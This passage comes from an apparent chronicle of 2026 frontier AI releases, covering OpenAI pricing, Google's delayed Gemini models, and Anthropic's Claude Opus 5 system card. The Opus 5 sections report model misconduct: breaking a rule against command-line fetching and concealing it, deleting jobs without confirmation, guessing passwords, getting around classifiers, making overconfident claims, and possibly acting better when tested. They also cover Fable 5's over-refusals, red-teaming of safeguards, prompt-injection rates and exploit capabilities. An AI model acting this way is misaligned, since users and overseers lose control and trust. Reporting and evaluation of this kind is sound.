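Work ran on OpenAI's servers on the web and on phones, but the desktop version could also use files on the user's computer. At first, conversations from the web and phone versions did not appear in the desktop version. Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's explanation of this and called it unsuccessful.

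### Why OpenAI sold the release on economy

Altman told CNBC that 2026 was the first year that AI spending had been a big topic for customers, and that "everyone's asking what we can do to help reduce spend or increase value". Products like ChatGPT Work made spending a more pressing concern, and OpenAI gave companies controls to limit what groups and individual employees could use.

OpenAI had its own reasons to save tokens. It wrote that demand for its models was growing faster than its computing capacity, and a model that needs fewer tokens per task lets the company serve more customers with the same chips. Altman also called the rising price of computing power and memory a "headwind" that OpenAI had to offset with better algorithms if it wanted to keep cutting prices.

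OpenAI could also beat Anthropic most clearly on cost. Early testers in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) praised GPT-5.6 as more reliable for regular tasks, but some thought Fable 5 had more raw intelligence. The investor Matt Shumer found Fable 5 "quite a bit better" on almost every task he tried. Dan Shipper, head of the company Every, recommended Fable 5 for crossing the galaxy and GPT-5.6 for getting around town. Most businesses' work is closer to everyday tasks, where a much lower bill may justify a small loss of quality.

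On July 30, three weeks after the launch, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20%. It attributed the cuts to efficiency gains, some of which Sol had helped to make. According to OpenAI, Sol had rewritten some of the low-level software that runs the models, which helped reduce the cost of serving Sol by 20%. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also pointed to pressure from cheaper Chinese models that anyone can download and run.

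OpenAI reported that Luna nearly matched GPT-5.5 on BrowseComp at about one twenty-fifth of the total cost. Luna scored 84.04% for $1.33 at launch prices, while GPT-5.5 had scored 84.36% for $33.27. Luna's tokens cost about a fifth as much as GPT-5.5's, so the rest of the saving must have come from using fewer tokens or more cached tokens, which are cheaper.

OpenAI cut Sol's price on August 21, four weeks after Anthropic launched Opus 5. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) gave the new price as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and described it as a promotion that would last at least until November 21. Reuters' *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model* (2026) linked the cut to growing competition from Anthropic and Chinese companies. Sol's output tokens had cost $5 per million more than those of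 Anthropic's Opus tier at launch, and cost $5 less after the cut.

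## May to October 2026: Google misses its dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google never released Gemini 3.5 Pro. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised the model for June, but in July the company was still testing it. At the end of September, a spokesperson confirmed that Google had dropped it. Between May and September, Google released four smaller, cheaper models instead. It released its next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, to the public on October 13.

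### The promise for June

Google's main Gemini models came in two sizes, the small, fast and cheap Flash and the larger, more capable Pro. On May 19, at its annual developer conference, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash without a Pro version. Pichai had told reporters beforehand that Google was already using 3.5 Pro internally and that "it will roll out to everyone next month", according to eWeek's *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It’s Still Not Here* (2026).

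The existing Pro model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had come out in February. Chavez (2026) reported in *Gemini 3.5 Flash* that the new Flash model beat it on coding and agent tests, but *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* put the new model behind the leading models in general intelligence, knowledge and coding. It was also expensive for a Flash model, at $1.50 per million input tokens and $9 per million output tokens, three times its predecessor's price.

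Google had not released 3.5 Pro by the end of June. In July the model appeared on Arena, a site where people compare AI models, and disappeared after 30 minutes. One user managed to run a single drawing test, according to 凤凰网's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026). Rumors then spread that the model would launch on July 17 and had beaten GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 in Google's internal tests, according to 华尔街见闻's *突发叫停！Gemini 3.5 Pro难产，谷歌跌入失望陷阱*. Other industry gossip put it level with Opus 4.5, a much older Anthropic model, and outsiders could not check either claim about its performance without a public release.

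### What Bloomberg found

On July 16 Bloomberg reported that 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule. Google had missed Pichai's date by only 16 days, but many people had expected the model at the May conference, according to Android Authority's *Google’s next flagship Gemini model reportedly stuck months behind schedule* (2026). Bloomberg's sources, who included ten current and former Google employees, described weak coding as a major problem. In late June Google changed Gemini's training data to try to improve its coding, but the results were disappointing. Li (2026), in *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance*, took this to mean that development had partly started over after the May announcement.

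Google had been working on the weakness for months. By April it had a coding "strike team" that directly involved its cofounder Sergey Brin and Koray Kavukcuoglu, then technology chief of its AI lab, Google DeepMind. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Brin wanted Google's models to become "primary developers" of code.

Bloomberg's sources also blamed the company's size. According to Outlook Business, several layers of stakeholders have a say in each Gemini release because the model has to work in products such as Search, Maps and YouTube. DeepMind, the cloud division and the Android team were each building their own coding tools for customers. Employees had to compete for computing power to use AI in their own work. Former employees said some engineers still thought that people should write all important code, although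 AI was generating 75% of Google's new code by April.

Google replied that it was "shipping quickly across a wide range of models" and keeping them cost-effective. It confirmed that it was testing 3.5 Pro with partners and talking to the US government about model testing, but gave no new date. Bloomberg's sources attributed the delay to the model itself, though the government talks might have seemed a likely cause after the government intervened against Anthropic and OpenAI in June.

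Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell nearly 3% on the news and were down 4.43% at one point. By midday on July 21 they were down nearly 6% since the day of the report, according to Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026). Other news may have contributed to the longer fall.

### Four Flash models in 106 days

Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash on July 21, three days before Anthropic launched Opus 5, and released two more Flash models by early September. The last column of the table gives the token cost of Anthropic's example coding session (62.5 cents with Opus 5), again assuming equal token use.

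| Model | Released | Price per million tokens at launch (input / output) | One-hour coding session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 19 | $1.50 / $9 | 21 cents |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 21 | $1.50 / $7.50 | 19 cents |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13 | $0.75 / $3.75 | 9 cents |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2 | $0.75 / $3.75 | 9 cents |

Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* reported that 3.6 Flash used 17% fewer output tokens than 3.5 Flash on the Artificial Analysis index, and up to 65% fewer in some tests, such as the coding benchmark DeepSWE. Combined with the lower output price, a 17% saving in tokens cuts the output part of a bill by about 31%. 3.6 Flash also scored higher than 3.5 Flash, with 49% against 37% on DeepSWE and 83% against 78.4% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer.

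The same day, Google released 3.5 Flash-Lite, an even cheaper model for jobs such as processing documents in bulk, at $0.30 and $2.50. It also announced 3.5 Flash Cyber, which finds and fixes security flaws, for governments and selected partners only. Google wrote that it would release 3.5 Pro "as soon as it's ready" and that it had already begun pre-training Gemini 4. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

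Gemini 3.7 Flash had an introductory price per token of half what 3.6 Flash had cost at launch, and Android Authority (2026) reported that it would double after December 31. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) listed 3.6 Flash at the same reduced price, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 at $2 and $10, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra at $2 and $12. OpenAI's Luna had cost far less than either Flash model since its price cut two weeks earlier.

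Gemini 3.8 Flash came closest to the flagships. Shao reported that it and Opus 5 each solved about 74% of the tasks in independent tests on DeepSWE v1.1, at an average cost of $2.36 per task for Gemini and $11.84 for Opus. Gemini took more steps and wrote more tokens, but its tokens were much cheaper. The comparison somewhat favors Gemini, because Opus ran at max effort, while Gemini ran at its high setting and at its introductory price. If that price doubles in January, as Google plans for 3.7 Flash, the same work would cost about $4.72 per task, still less than half of what Opus 5 cost.

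Artificial Analysis found that 3.8 Flash also cost about 40% more per task than 3.7 Flash at the same token prices, because it wrote 30% more output tokens and took more turns. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* advises customers who care most about efficiency to lower the effort setting or stay with 3.7 Flash.

### Why a cheap model did not replace the flagship

At these prices, a customer could run 3.8 Flash on a coding task five times for the cost of one attempt by Opus 5. That is a good deal if the cheaper model sometimes succeeds and software can check the results, but not if a person has to check every attempt. Companies buy a flagship for tasks the cheaper model cannot do however many times it tries, and for work where mistakes are expensive.

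The gap was still wide in July. On GDPval-AA v2, which rates professional work, 3.6 Flash scored 1,421 and OpenAI's Sol scored 1,748. At those ratings, a judge comparing the two models' work would be expected to prefer Flash's about 13% of the time. After the jump to 3.8 Flash, Google's best public model had a strong coding result but still ranked only tenth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

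Flash models suited Google for other reasons. They need less computing power to modify, so several research teams can try different changes at once, according to people the Wall Street Journal interviewed. Google said that teams of AI agents had repeatedly tested and refined 3.8 Flash during its development. Google was also short of computing power while developers' use of its models rose from 16 billion to 22 billion tokens a minute in one quarter. Serving a small model leaves more capacity for other customers.

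Rapid progress with Flash may have made 3.5 Pro harder to finish. The Journal reported that Google had discarded internal candidates for the model because they did not improve enough on Flash. A larger model costs more to run, so it has to be clearly better than the small one to be worth selling.

In July Axios wrote that Google was offering a portfolio of models for different jobs instead of betting on a single flagship. That matched what Google was selling, but the company was still trying to finish 3.5 Pro. It emphasized price at least partly because it had no flagship to advertise.

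### The cancellation report

On August 5 Google reorganized DeepMind. Its cofounder Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day leadership and Kavukcuoglu took over. Jeff Dean, one of the leaders of Gemini, left to start a company with three other senior researchers. Two days later the research firm SemiAnalysis published a scathing assessment, *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*. In it, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) wrote that Google had "silently canceled" Gemini 3.5 Pro and was promoting Gemini 4 in its place, but they did not say how they knew.

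Kan and colleagues also argued that Google had given its own lab too little computing power. They estimated that Google was selling more than a fifth of the AI chips it would ship between mid-2026 and the end of 2027 directly to Anthropic, and renting Anthropic many more. Google therefore stood to profit from its rival's growth whatever happened to Gemini. They put the odds of Google ever regaining the lead at "basically zero".

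Google's public position was that 3.5 Pro was still coming. 凤凰网 reported the cancellation claim alongside Pichai's statement to investors that he was confident Gemini would stay at the forefront, but he said that in July, before SemiAnalysis published, and was speaking about Gemini in general. Google's website contradicted the claim more directly, since Shao found 3.5 Pro still marked "coming soon" there on September 3. On August 13, Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026) also treated it as a promised model that Google had yet to deliver. None of this is an explicit denial, and the website notice may have been out of date.

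When Google announced Gemini 4, a spokesperson told Reuters that the company no longer planned to release 3.5 Pro, according to The Express Tribune's *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026). SemiAnalysis was right about the outcome, though Google may not have made the decision until after August 7. The spokesperson also said that Argon was larger than Google's previous Pro models, so it was not simply 3.5 Pro under a new name.

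### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Argon on September 30 but at first gave it only to its own staff and to members of its Fairwind Program for cybersecurity defenders. More than 650 organizations, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, had joined the program, according to Riley (2026), in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*. Google said it was taking part in the government's voluntary process for early access to models and was still strengthening Argon's safeguards against misuse. It set no date for a public release.

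The wait lasted 13 days, the same as for GPT-5.6. On October 13, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access to the model for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers under the heading "available for everyone". Consumers got it through Google's paid Pro and Ultra subscriptions. The announcement came 15 weeks after the end of June, Google's original deadline for a new flagship.

By then Argon had newer rivals than 3.5 Pro would have had in June. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic had released Opus 5.5, both in September. The scores below come from Google's own comparisons.

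| Test | What it covers | Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Long engineering tasks in real code | 77.9% | 74.1% | 74.2% |
| FrontierSWE 2 | Software engineering | 55% | 65.5% | 62.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 57.1% | 59.1% | 59.6% |
| AutomationBench | Business tasks from start to finish | 51.3% | 41.4% | 42.5% |
| OSWorld-2.1 | Operating a computer | 74.7% | 80.9% | 87.2% |
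| GraphWalks | Reasoning over very long inputs | 84.2% | 71.8% | 66.8% |

Argon had a mixed record in coding, the weakness that had delayed 3.5 Pro. VentureBeat counted Argon as the outright leader on 12 of the 18 benchmarks that Google published in September, but that count depends heavily on which tests Google chose. A later Google DeepMind comparison, which added Argon's successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, used a partly different set of 17 tests. Argon beat both Astra and Opus 5.5 on only five of them.

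In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Argon at 53 on its Intelligence Index, level with Astra, 12 points above Gemini 3.8 Flash and 23 above Gemini 3.1 Pro. The firm again counted Google among the top three labs, less than eight weeks after SemiAnalysis had written the company off. These scores are not comparable with the ones OpenAI published in July, which came from version 4.1 of the index. DeepMind's later comparison used version 5.0, on which Argon trailed Astra by 50 to 57.

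Argon was also less likely to guess. On a test of factual knowledge, it answered 50% of the questions correctly, compared with 63% for Astra. When Argon did not give the correct answer, it usually admitted that it did not know. It gave a wrong answer in 15% of those cases, compared with 51% for Astra, which works out to seven or eight wrong answers per 100 questions for Argon and about 19 for Astra.

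Google had lost its advantage on cost, however. Argon's list price was $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the same as Sol's after OpenAI's August cut, though Google halved it for at least the first month. Argon used an average of 62,000 output tokens per task on the index, compared with 27,000 for Astra. A task on Argon cost $1.99 with the discount and would cost $3.98 without it, compared with $3.26 on Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52, one point less than Argon, at about 74 cents per task.

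Bloomberg reported on the day of the announcement that some Google employees who had tried Argon were unimpressed. Google called that report inaccurate, according to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026). Tulsee Doshi, who runs Gemini products at DeepMind, told Mills that many employees were relying on the model for their hardest coding and research problems.

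## July 24, 2026: Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on Friday, July 24, fifteen days after OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public. Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 had all come out in June, so Opus 5 was the company's fourth model in under two months. Its predecessor, Opus 4.8, had come out only in May. Anthropic promised nearly the ability of Fable 5 at half the price. The test results largely support that claim for coding and office work, but they are less encouraging for long projects that the model carries out on its own.

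### Two complaints about Fable 5

Users of Fable 5 had complained that it used too many tokens and refused legitimate work. Forlini reported that the model's safeguards interfered with coding, cybersecurity, some biology and AI model development. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a review in the newsletter The Batch, added that the model refused harmless science questions and was missing from most subscription plans.

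Refusals could do harm in an emergency. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, Hugging Face staff asked a US frontier model for help. It refused, so they used a Chinese open model instead. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that analyzing an attack "looks a lot like preparing one". He did not name the model that refused, so it may not have been Fable 5.

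Opus 5 kept the list price of Opus 4.8, $5 for input and $25 for output per million tokens, which is half of Fable 5's. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 scored 70% at $8.23 per task on CursorBench 3.2, a coding test from the maker of the Cursor programming tool, while Fable 5 scored 70.5% at $17.32. Half of Fable 5's cost would be $8.66, so the lower token price explains almost all of the saving. On this test, Opus 5 used nearly as many tokens as Fable 5, which some customers thought used too many.

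The savings varied by test. On the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, Opus 5 beat Fable 5's best score for just over a third of the cost, so it must have used fewer tokens as well as costing less per token. On Artificial Analysis' index, it cost only about a quarter less than Fable 5.

Opus 5 became the default model on Claude's Max plan, which costs $100 to $200 a month, and the strongest model on the $20 Pro plan. It accepts up to a million tokens of text and images at a time and can write up to 128,000 tokens. A fast mode runs about 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price, the same as Fable 5's standard price. Anthropic also gave developers a test version of a feature that lets them change a model's tools mid-conversation without losing the discount on stored text.

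### The headline results

The scores below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report of almost 200 pages on the model's abilities and safety. The last column shows who tested Opus 5.

| Test | What it covers | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-Bench v0.1 | Hard command-line tasks in science and engineering | 43.3% | 21.1% | 33.8% | 34.4% | Harbor |
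| AutomationBench | Business tasks from start to finish | 26% | 17% | 17.4% | 18.1% | Zapier |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 70.6% | 55.7% | 66.1% | 62.6% | Anthropic |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar games | 30.2% | 1.5% | not given | 7.8% | ARC Prize Foundation |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | Code changes ready to use | 53.4% | 46.5% | 53.5% | 47.5% | Cognition |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software engineering | 79.2% | 69.2% | 80% | 64.6% | Anthropic |
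| DeepSWE v1.1 | Long engineering tasks | 68.8% | 59% | 69.7% | 72.7% | Anthropic |

Opus 5 trails Fable 5 by less than a point on each of the last three tests, all of them for coding. It beat Fable 5 on eight of the 13 benchmarks in Anthropic's comparison, according to SiliconANGLE. The claim that Opus 5 "comes close to" Fable 5 was therefore modest for everyday work. On Anthropic's index of general ability, which combines results from many benchmarks, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a gap well within the margin of error.

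Most of these scores come from max effort, not the default setting. The effort level made little difference on AutomationBench, where Opus 5 still passed 24% of the tasks at medium effort. Each task cost 89 cents, less than half of what it cost with Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the model's pass rate was about 1.5 times that of the next-best model at the same cost per task. But the best model on the market still failed about three out of four tasks. Zapier counts a task as passed only if every required change in the simulated company's software is correct.

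Opus 5 scored highest on FrontierCode at medium effort, because at the highest effort levels it made improvements that nobody had asked for, and the graders penalized them. Anthropic found that a short instruction to stay within the task recovered most of the loss, but it reported the scores without that instruction.

The widest lead was on ARC-AGI-3. The test puts a model in a series of simple games without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and goal of each one. Its score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people. Opus 5 scored 30.2%, nearly four times Sol's 7.8%, though Anthropic's announcement said it scored three times as high as the next-best model. In one game, Opus 5 worked out an equation for how shapes reflect in mirrors, then calculated where every piece should go before moving any.

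ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of ARC-AGI-3, asks models to infer a hidden rule from a few examples. Sol scored 92.5% on it and Opus 5 scored 90.4%, so Opus 5's result on ARC-AGI-3 does not show that it is the better reasoner in general.

OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.6 gave no OSWorld score for Fable 5. Anthropic reports 66.1%, which puts Fable 5 ahead of Sol as well. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic tested its own models but took Sol's score from OpenAI.

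### The footnote on Frontier-Bench

Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 "more than doubles" its predecessor's performance is based on Frontier-Bench, a set of 74 tasks in fields such as computational biology, physics simulation and computer-aided design. Harbor, an outside evaluator, produced the scores in the table. Anthropic did a separate run for the launch announcement's chart of score against effort and gives the conditions in a footnote to the chart.

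Anthropic ran each model the same way, using mini-SWE-agent, a simple public harness, on rented cloud servers and averaging five attempts at each task. Opus 5 scored 44.4% at extra high effort, Sol 37.5%, Fable 5 33.7% and Opus 4.8 18.7%. Opus 5's lead over Sol amounts to about five of the 74 tasks. Even at low effort, where it wrote 64% fewer output tokens, Opus 5 scored 25% and beat Opus 4.8.

According to the footnote, Opus 4.8 also took over whenever a safety classifier blocked a request. Classifiers intervened in only 4% of Opus 5's attempts but in 26% of Fable 5's, so Fable 5's score depended partly on a much weaker model.

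If the interrupted attempts averaged 18.7%, the same as Opus 4.8's own attempts, Fable 5 must have averaged about 39% on the others, which is enough to overtake Sol but not Opus 5. This rough estimate assumes that the blocked tasks were as hard as the rest, which nobody outside Anthropic can check. The lower score is the relevant one for customers, since they get the classifiers too, but it understates what the model itself can do.

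### Reading a drawing without seeing it

One Frontier-Bench task became the best-known story of the launch. The model receives an engineering drawing of a machine part and must write code that rebuilds the part as a solid object in FreeCAD, a free design program. The testers deliberately gave the model no way to view the drawing.

However, Opus 5 had the image file, which is a grid of numbers that record the color of each point. It wrote a program to find lines and edges in those numbers and measure the distances between them, then used the part's geometry to write the FreeCAD code. Anthropic says that Opus 5 did this repeatedly and that no competing model with the same set-up solved the task in five attempts.

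Anthropic chose this example to advertise the model, so it doesn't show how Opus 5 typically performs. But it does illustrate what early users also described, that Opus 5 checks its own work and looks for another approach when the obvious one isn't available. An engineer at a trading firm had it build a data feed for a new exchange, and when it found no live data to test against, it wrote its own test program.

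The same persistence can be a problem when the obvious approach has been blocked on purpose. During Anthropic's internal use, a near-final version of Opus 5 could not open a website with its approved tool, and its instructions forbade using the command line to fetch web pages. The model considered the rule, rationalized an exception, fetched the page from the command line and did not tell the user. At that point, the output of an Anthropic tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions included the words "deceptive" and "dishonest".

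### The automated behavioral audit

Anthropic called Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date", meaning that it came closer than earlier models to behaving as the company intended. The main evidence is an automated audit in which AI models test other AI models.

The audit starts from about 1,600 descriptions of situations, most written by people. Some invite the model being tested to help with fraud or weapons. Others give it an opportunity to deceive a user, delete data or undermine Anthropic's own safety work. For each situation, an investigator model plays the user, writes the instructions and supplies the tools, some of them on real but isolated computers. The investigator can rewind a conversation and try another approach. Each situation runs twice, for about 3,200 sessions per tested model. A judge model reads the sessions and scores the behavior on several dozen measures, such as deception,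 cooperation with misuse and reckless use of tools.

Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 on most of these measures. It cooperated with misuse less than any other model in the audit and took far fewer reckless actions. But it ignored explicit instructions about as often as Opus 4.8 and slightly more often than Mythos 5. In one session, after a reminder to get fresh confirmation before deleting anything, it treated the user's earlier request to "clean up the batch" as sufficient and deleted 120 jobs.

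These scores are useful for ranking models, but a customer can't use them to estimate how often Opus 5 will misbehave, because the test situations are mostly unusual, as Anthropic also says. Anthropic's own models served as investigators and judge, so a fault common to all of them could go unnoticed. Anthropic also had Mythos 5 compare a draft of this part of the system card with internal discussions. Mythos 5 judged the draft honest but found that it understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later withdrew them, and Anthropic revised the text.

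Overconfidence was the clearest fault Anthropic found in its review of about 1.5 million training sessions. In one session, Opus 5 privately treated its answer to a picture puzzle as a guess, then told the user that only one option fitted the geometry. On a test of factual knowledge without web access, Opus 5 gave more correct answers than Opus 4.8 but also more wrong ones, because it less often said it didn't know.

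In everyday use inside Anthropic, the model tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. Each time, it did so to complete the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. In one case, an early version that had been accidentally logged out of a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords.

Britain's AI Security Institute provided the main outside check on this part of the safety case. It tested whether an early version of Opus 5, working as a research assistant, would sabotage AI safety research, and found no cases of it. When the institute started the model partway through an act of sabotage, Opus 5 continued in 2 of 1,482 cases (0.1%), compared with 13.6% for Mythos 5. But when asked to tell real usage from an artificial copy, Opus 5 was right 95% of the time. The institute said it could not rule out that the model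 behaves better when it recognizes a test.

Anthropic concluded that the risk of serious harm from Opus 5 acting against its developers' intentions was "very low". Within weeks, in the system card for two later models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it cited "increased uncertainty" about its assessments after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

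The argument for giving Opus 5 looser safeguards than Fable 5 depends on Opus 5 being less dangerous. Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of its training, but the model improved at them as its general ability grew. The results below come from Anthropic's own tests with the safeguards off.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: share of programs in which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
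| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: simulated attack tasks solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47% |

OSS-Fuzz tests whether a model can find a flaw that crashes a program and then turn the crash into control over the program. Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but fell well behind at exploiting them. SiliconANGLE wrote that Opus 5 scored zero on an internal exploit benchmark, but the system card records four complete exploits on OSS-Fuzz alone. Opus 5 also produced six times as many Firefox exploits as the model it replaced.

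Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 remained behind Mythos 5 in evaluations that included government partners. But the AI Security Institute, whose findings Anthropic reproduced in full, judged the two models "similarly capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once inside them. In one simulation, Opus 5 completed the attack in eight of ten attempts. In a harder simulation with basic defenses, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any model before it, although it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5.

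The two sets of results are compatible. The institute's simulated networks have the weaknesses common in real ones, such as outdated software and reused passwords, so an attacker needs patience and planning more than a new exploit. Many small businesses have networks like these. However, the simulations had no human defenders, and the institute tested early versions of the model.

### Safeguards and the 85% figure

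Opus 5's cybersecurity safeguards use a small monitoring program that reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a separate AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. The safeguards let customers search source code for flaws, which Fable 5's did not, but still block requests to write exploits, break into systems or look for flaws in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which most software ships. Allowing searches only in source code roughly separates defenders, who usually have it, from attackers, who often do not.

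Based on its own testing, Anthropic expected the classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. On Frontier-Bench, the share of attempts with an intervention also fell by about 85%, from 26% to 4%, but this is only a partial check because the benchmark's science and engineering problems are not typical customer traffic.

The fallback to Opus 4.8 is on by default in Anthropic's apps, but developers who use the API have to turn it on. In the behavioral audit, Opus 5 with the fallback scored slightly worse than Opus 5 alone, because Opus 4.8 was more willing to go along with harmful requests. Anthropic still considered the combination safer because Opus 4.8 can do less damage.

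Three outside firms tried to break the safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one of the forbidden tasks, using a method tailored to that task. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and failed, as did an automated attacker from Gray Swan with 150 attempts at each task. None found a technique that worked across many tasks, though a determined attacker would have far more than 100 hours.

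Companies that let agents read their email and documents also risk prompt injection, in which a web page or message contains hidden instructions that the agent obeys. Anthropic tested models on a set of attacks compiled with Gray Swan and the British and American government testing bodies. An attacker given 15 attempts succeeded 2% of the time against Opus 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 20% against Sol.

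In biology, Anthropic went back to safeguards like those of Opus 4.8, so ordinary questions no longer led to a fallback. It also sent biology requests that Fable 5 blocked to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. The case for these changes is weaker than the one in cybersecurity. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on several automated biology tests. Anthropic also skipped its trials with human experts because it reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable than Mythos 5, an assumption the trials could have tested.

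### Where Anthropic still recommended Fable 5

Anthropic relied heavily on a small experiment to argue that Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5 in biology. Each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 made two attempts. In the first, it dropped the requirement that the designs not attach to the second protein, then delivered 17 unranked designs. The second attempt produced nothing, and the model was silent for the last eight hours.

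Opus 5 had become stuck checking its own work, a habit that had helped it do well on shorter tasks. Three runs are too few to measure the difference between the models, but the result fits Anthropic's advice to customers. Dianne Penn, a product leader at the company, told Reuters that customers should choose Opus 5 for value and Fable 5 for "days-long, very autonomous projects", according to The News International's *Anthropic rolls out Opus 5 AI model* (2026). *Claude Debuts Another Opus* also rated Fable 5 as the better choice for recalling facts, because Opus 5 was more likely to invent them.

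### Early reactions

The first reviews were favorable but mostly based on Anthropic's own material. Willison (2026) reported on launch day that "the buzz is positive" but had not yet tested the model properly. He thought the FreeCAD story might mean the model was "relentlessly proactive", and hoped its weakness at exploits would keep the US government from shutting it down, as had happened to Fable 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi read the system card as an attempt at "the best of both worlds", with Fable-level results on practical tasks and less ability in the most dangerous fields. He thought most work did not need a model as large as Mythos.

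Anthropic's announcement included more than 20 testimonials from customers with early access. Cursor described "near Fable 5 intelligence at Opus speed and cost", and one customer reported that Opus 5 was nine percentage points more accurate than Opus 4.8 at financial modeling and took 60% less time. Most of the praise compared Opus 5 with older Opus models, so it offers little evidence of how the model performs against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. The system card gives a more candid account of the same trial period, including outside users' complaints about invented data, confident claims that the model later retracted, unfinished work, and worse results at higher effort.

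*Claude Debuts Another Opus* gave the most balanced verdict. It called the model a welcome update for most developers and credited Anthropic with addressing many of the complaints about Fable 5. It also found Opus 5 "still quite pricey" while other companies were competing on speed and low cost. It said Anthropic was betting that customers in fields such as software engineering and cybersecurity would pay extra for a more knowledgeable model.

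## Independent comparisons of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and how long they held

Opus 5 took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index the day it came out, one point ahead of Fable 5 and two ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. A second independent index put Sol ahead of both Anthropic models. The evidence is clearer that Sol did similar work for less money than Opus 5, even though its output tokens had the higher list price. By early September each company had released a stronger model.

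### A two-point race

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test results. Version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in June, gave 20% of the weight to GDPval-AA, a set of office tasks. Command-line work counted for 16%, banking tasks for 14% and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, for 12%. The rest covered factual knowledge, science, scientific programming and long documents.

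With every model at max effort, Opus 5 scored 61 and Fable 5 scored 60, which Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) called "effectively tied". Sol scored 59. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, scored 57, and Opus 4.8 scored 56. In mid-July, before Opus 5 arrived, six companies had a model above 50, up from two in early June, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026).

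Artificial Analysis sells none of these models, but it tested both Opus 5 and Sol with their makers' cooperation before release. It ran Opus 5 with the fallback to Opus 4.8 switched on, so Opus 5's score includes the effect of blocked requests.

The research institute Epoch AI combines benchmarks differently and got a different order. It scored Opus 5 at 159 and Fable 5 at 161, with Sol ahead of both, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. On Epoch's software engineering tests alone, Opus 5 and Fable 5 tied at 161, and Sol led again. Since the two averages disagree about which model is first, the choice of tests probably matters more than the gap between the models.

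The only lopsided result was on ARC-AGI-3, where Opus 5 scored nearly four times as high as Sol. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the run cost $20,700 for Opus 5 at high effort, 18% less than the $25,100 for Sol at max. The Intelligence Index contains no test of this kind, so the result did not raise Opus 5's score there.

Tests by two other outside bodies, METR and the AI Security Institute, do not settle the comparison. METR did not trust its own result for Sol, and the two models' success rates in the institute's simulated network attacks were too close to show which model was better.

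### Which work suited which model

The ARC Prize Foundation ran ARC-AGI-3, and Artificial Analysis ran the other tests in the table.

| Test | What it covers | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
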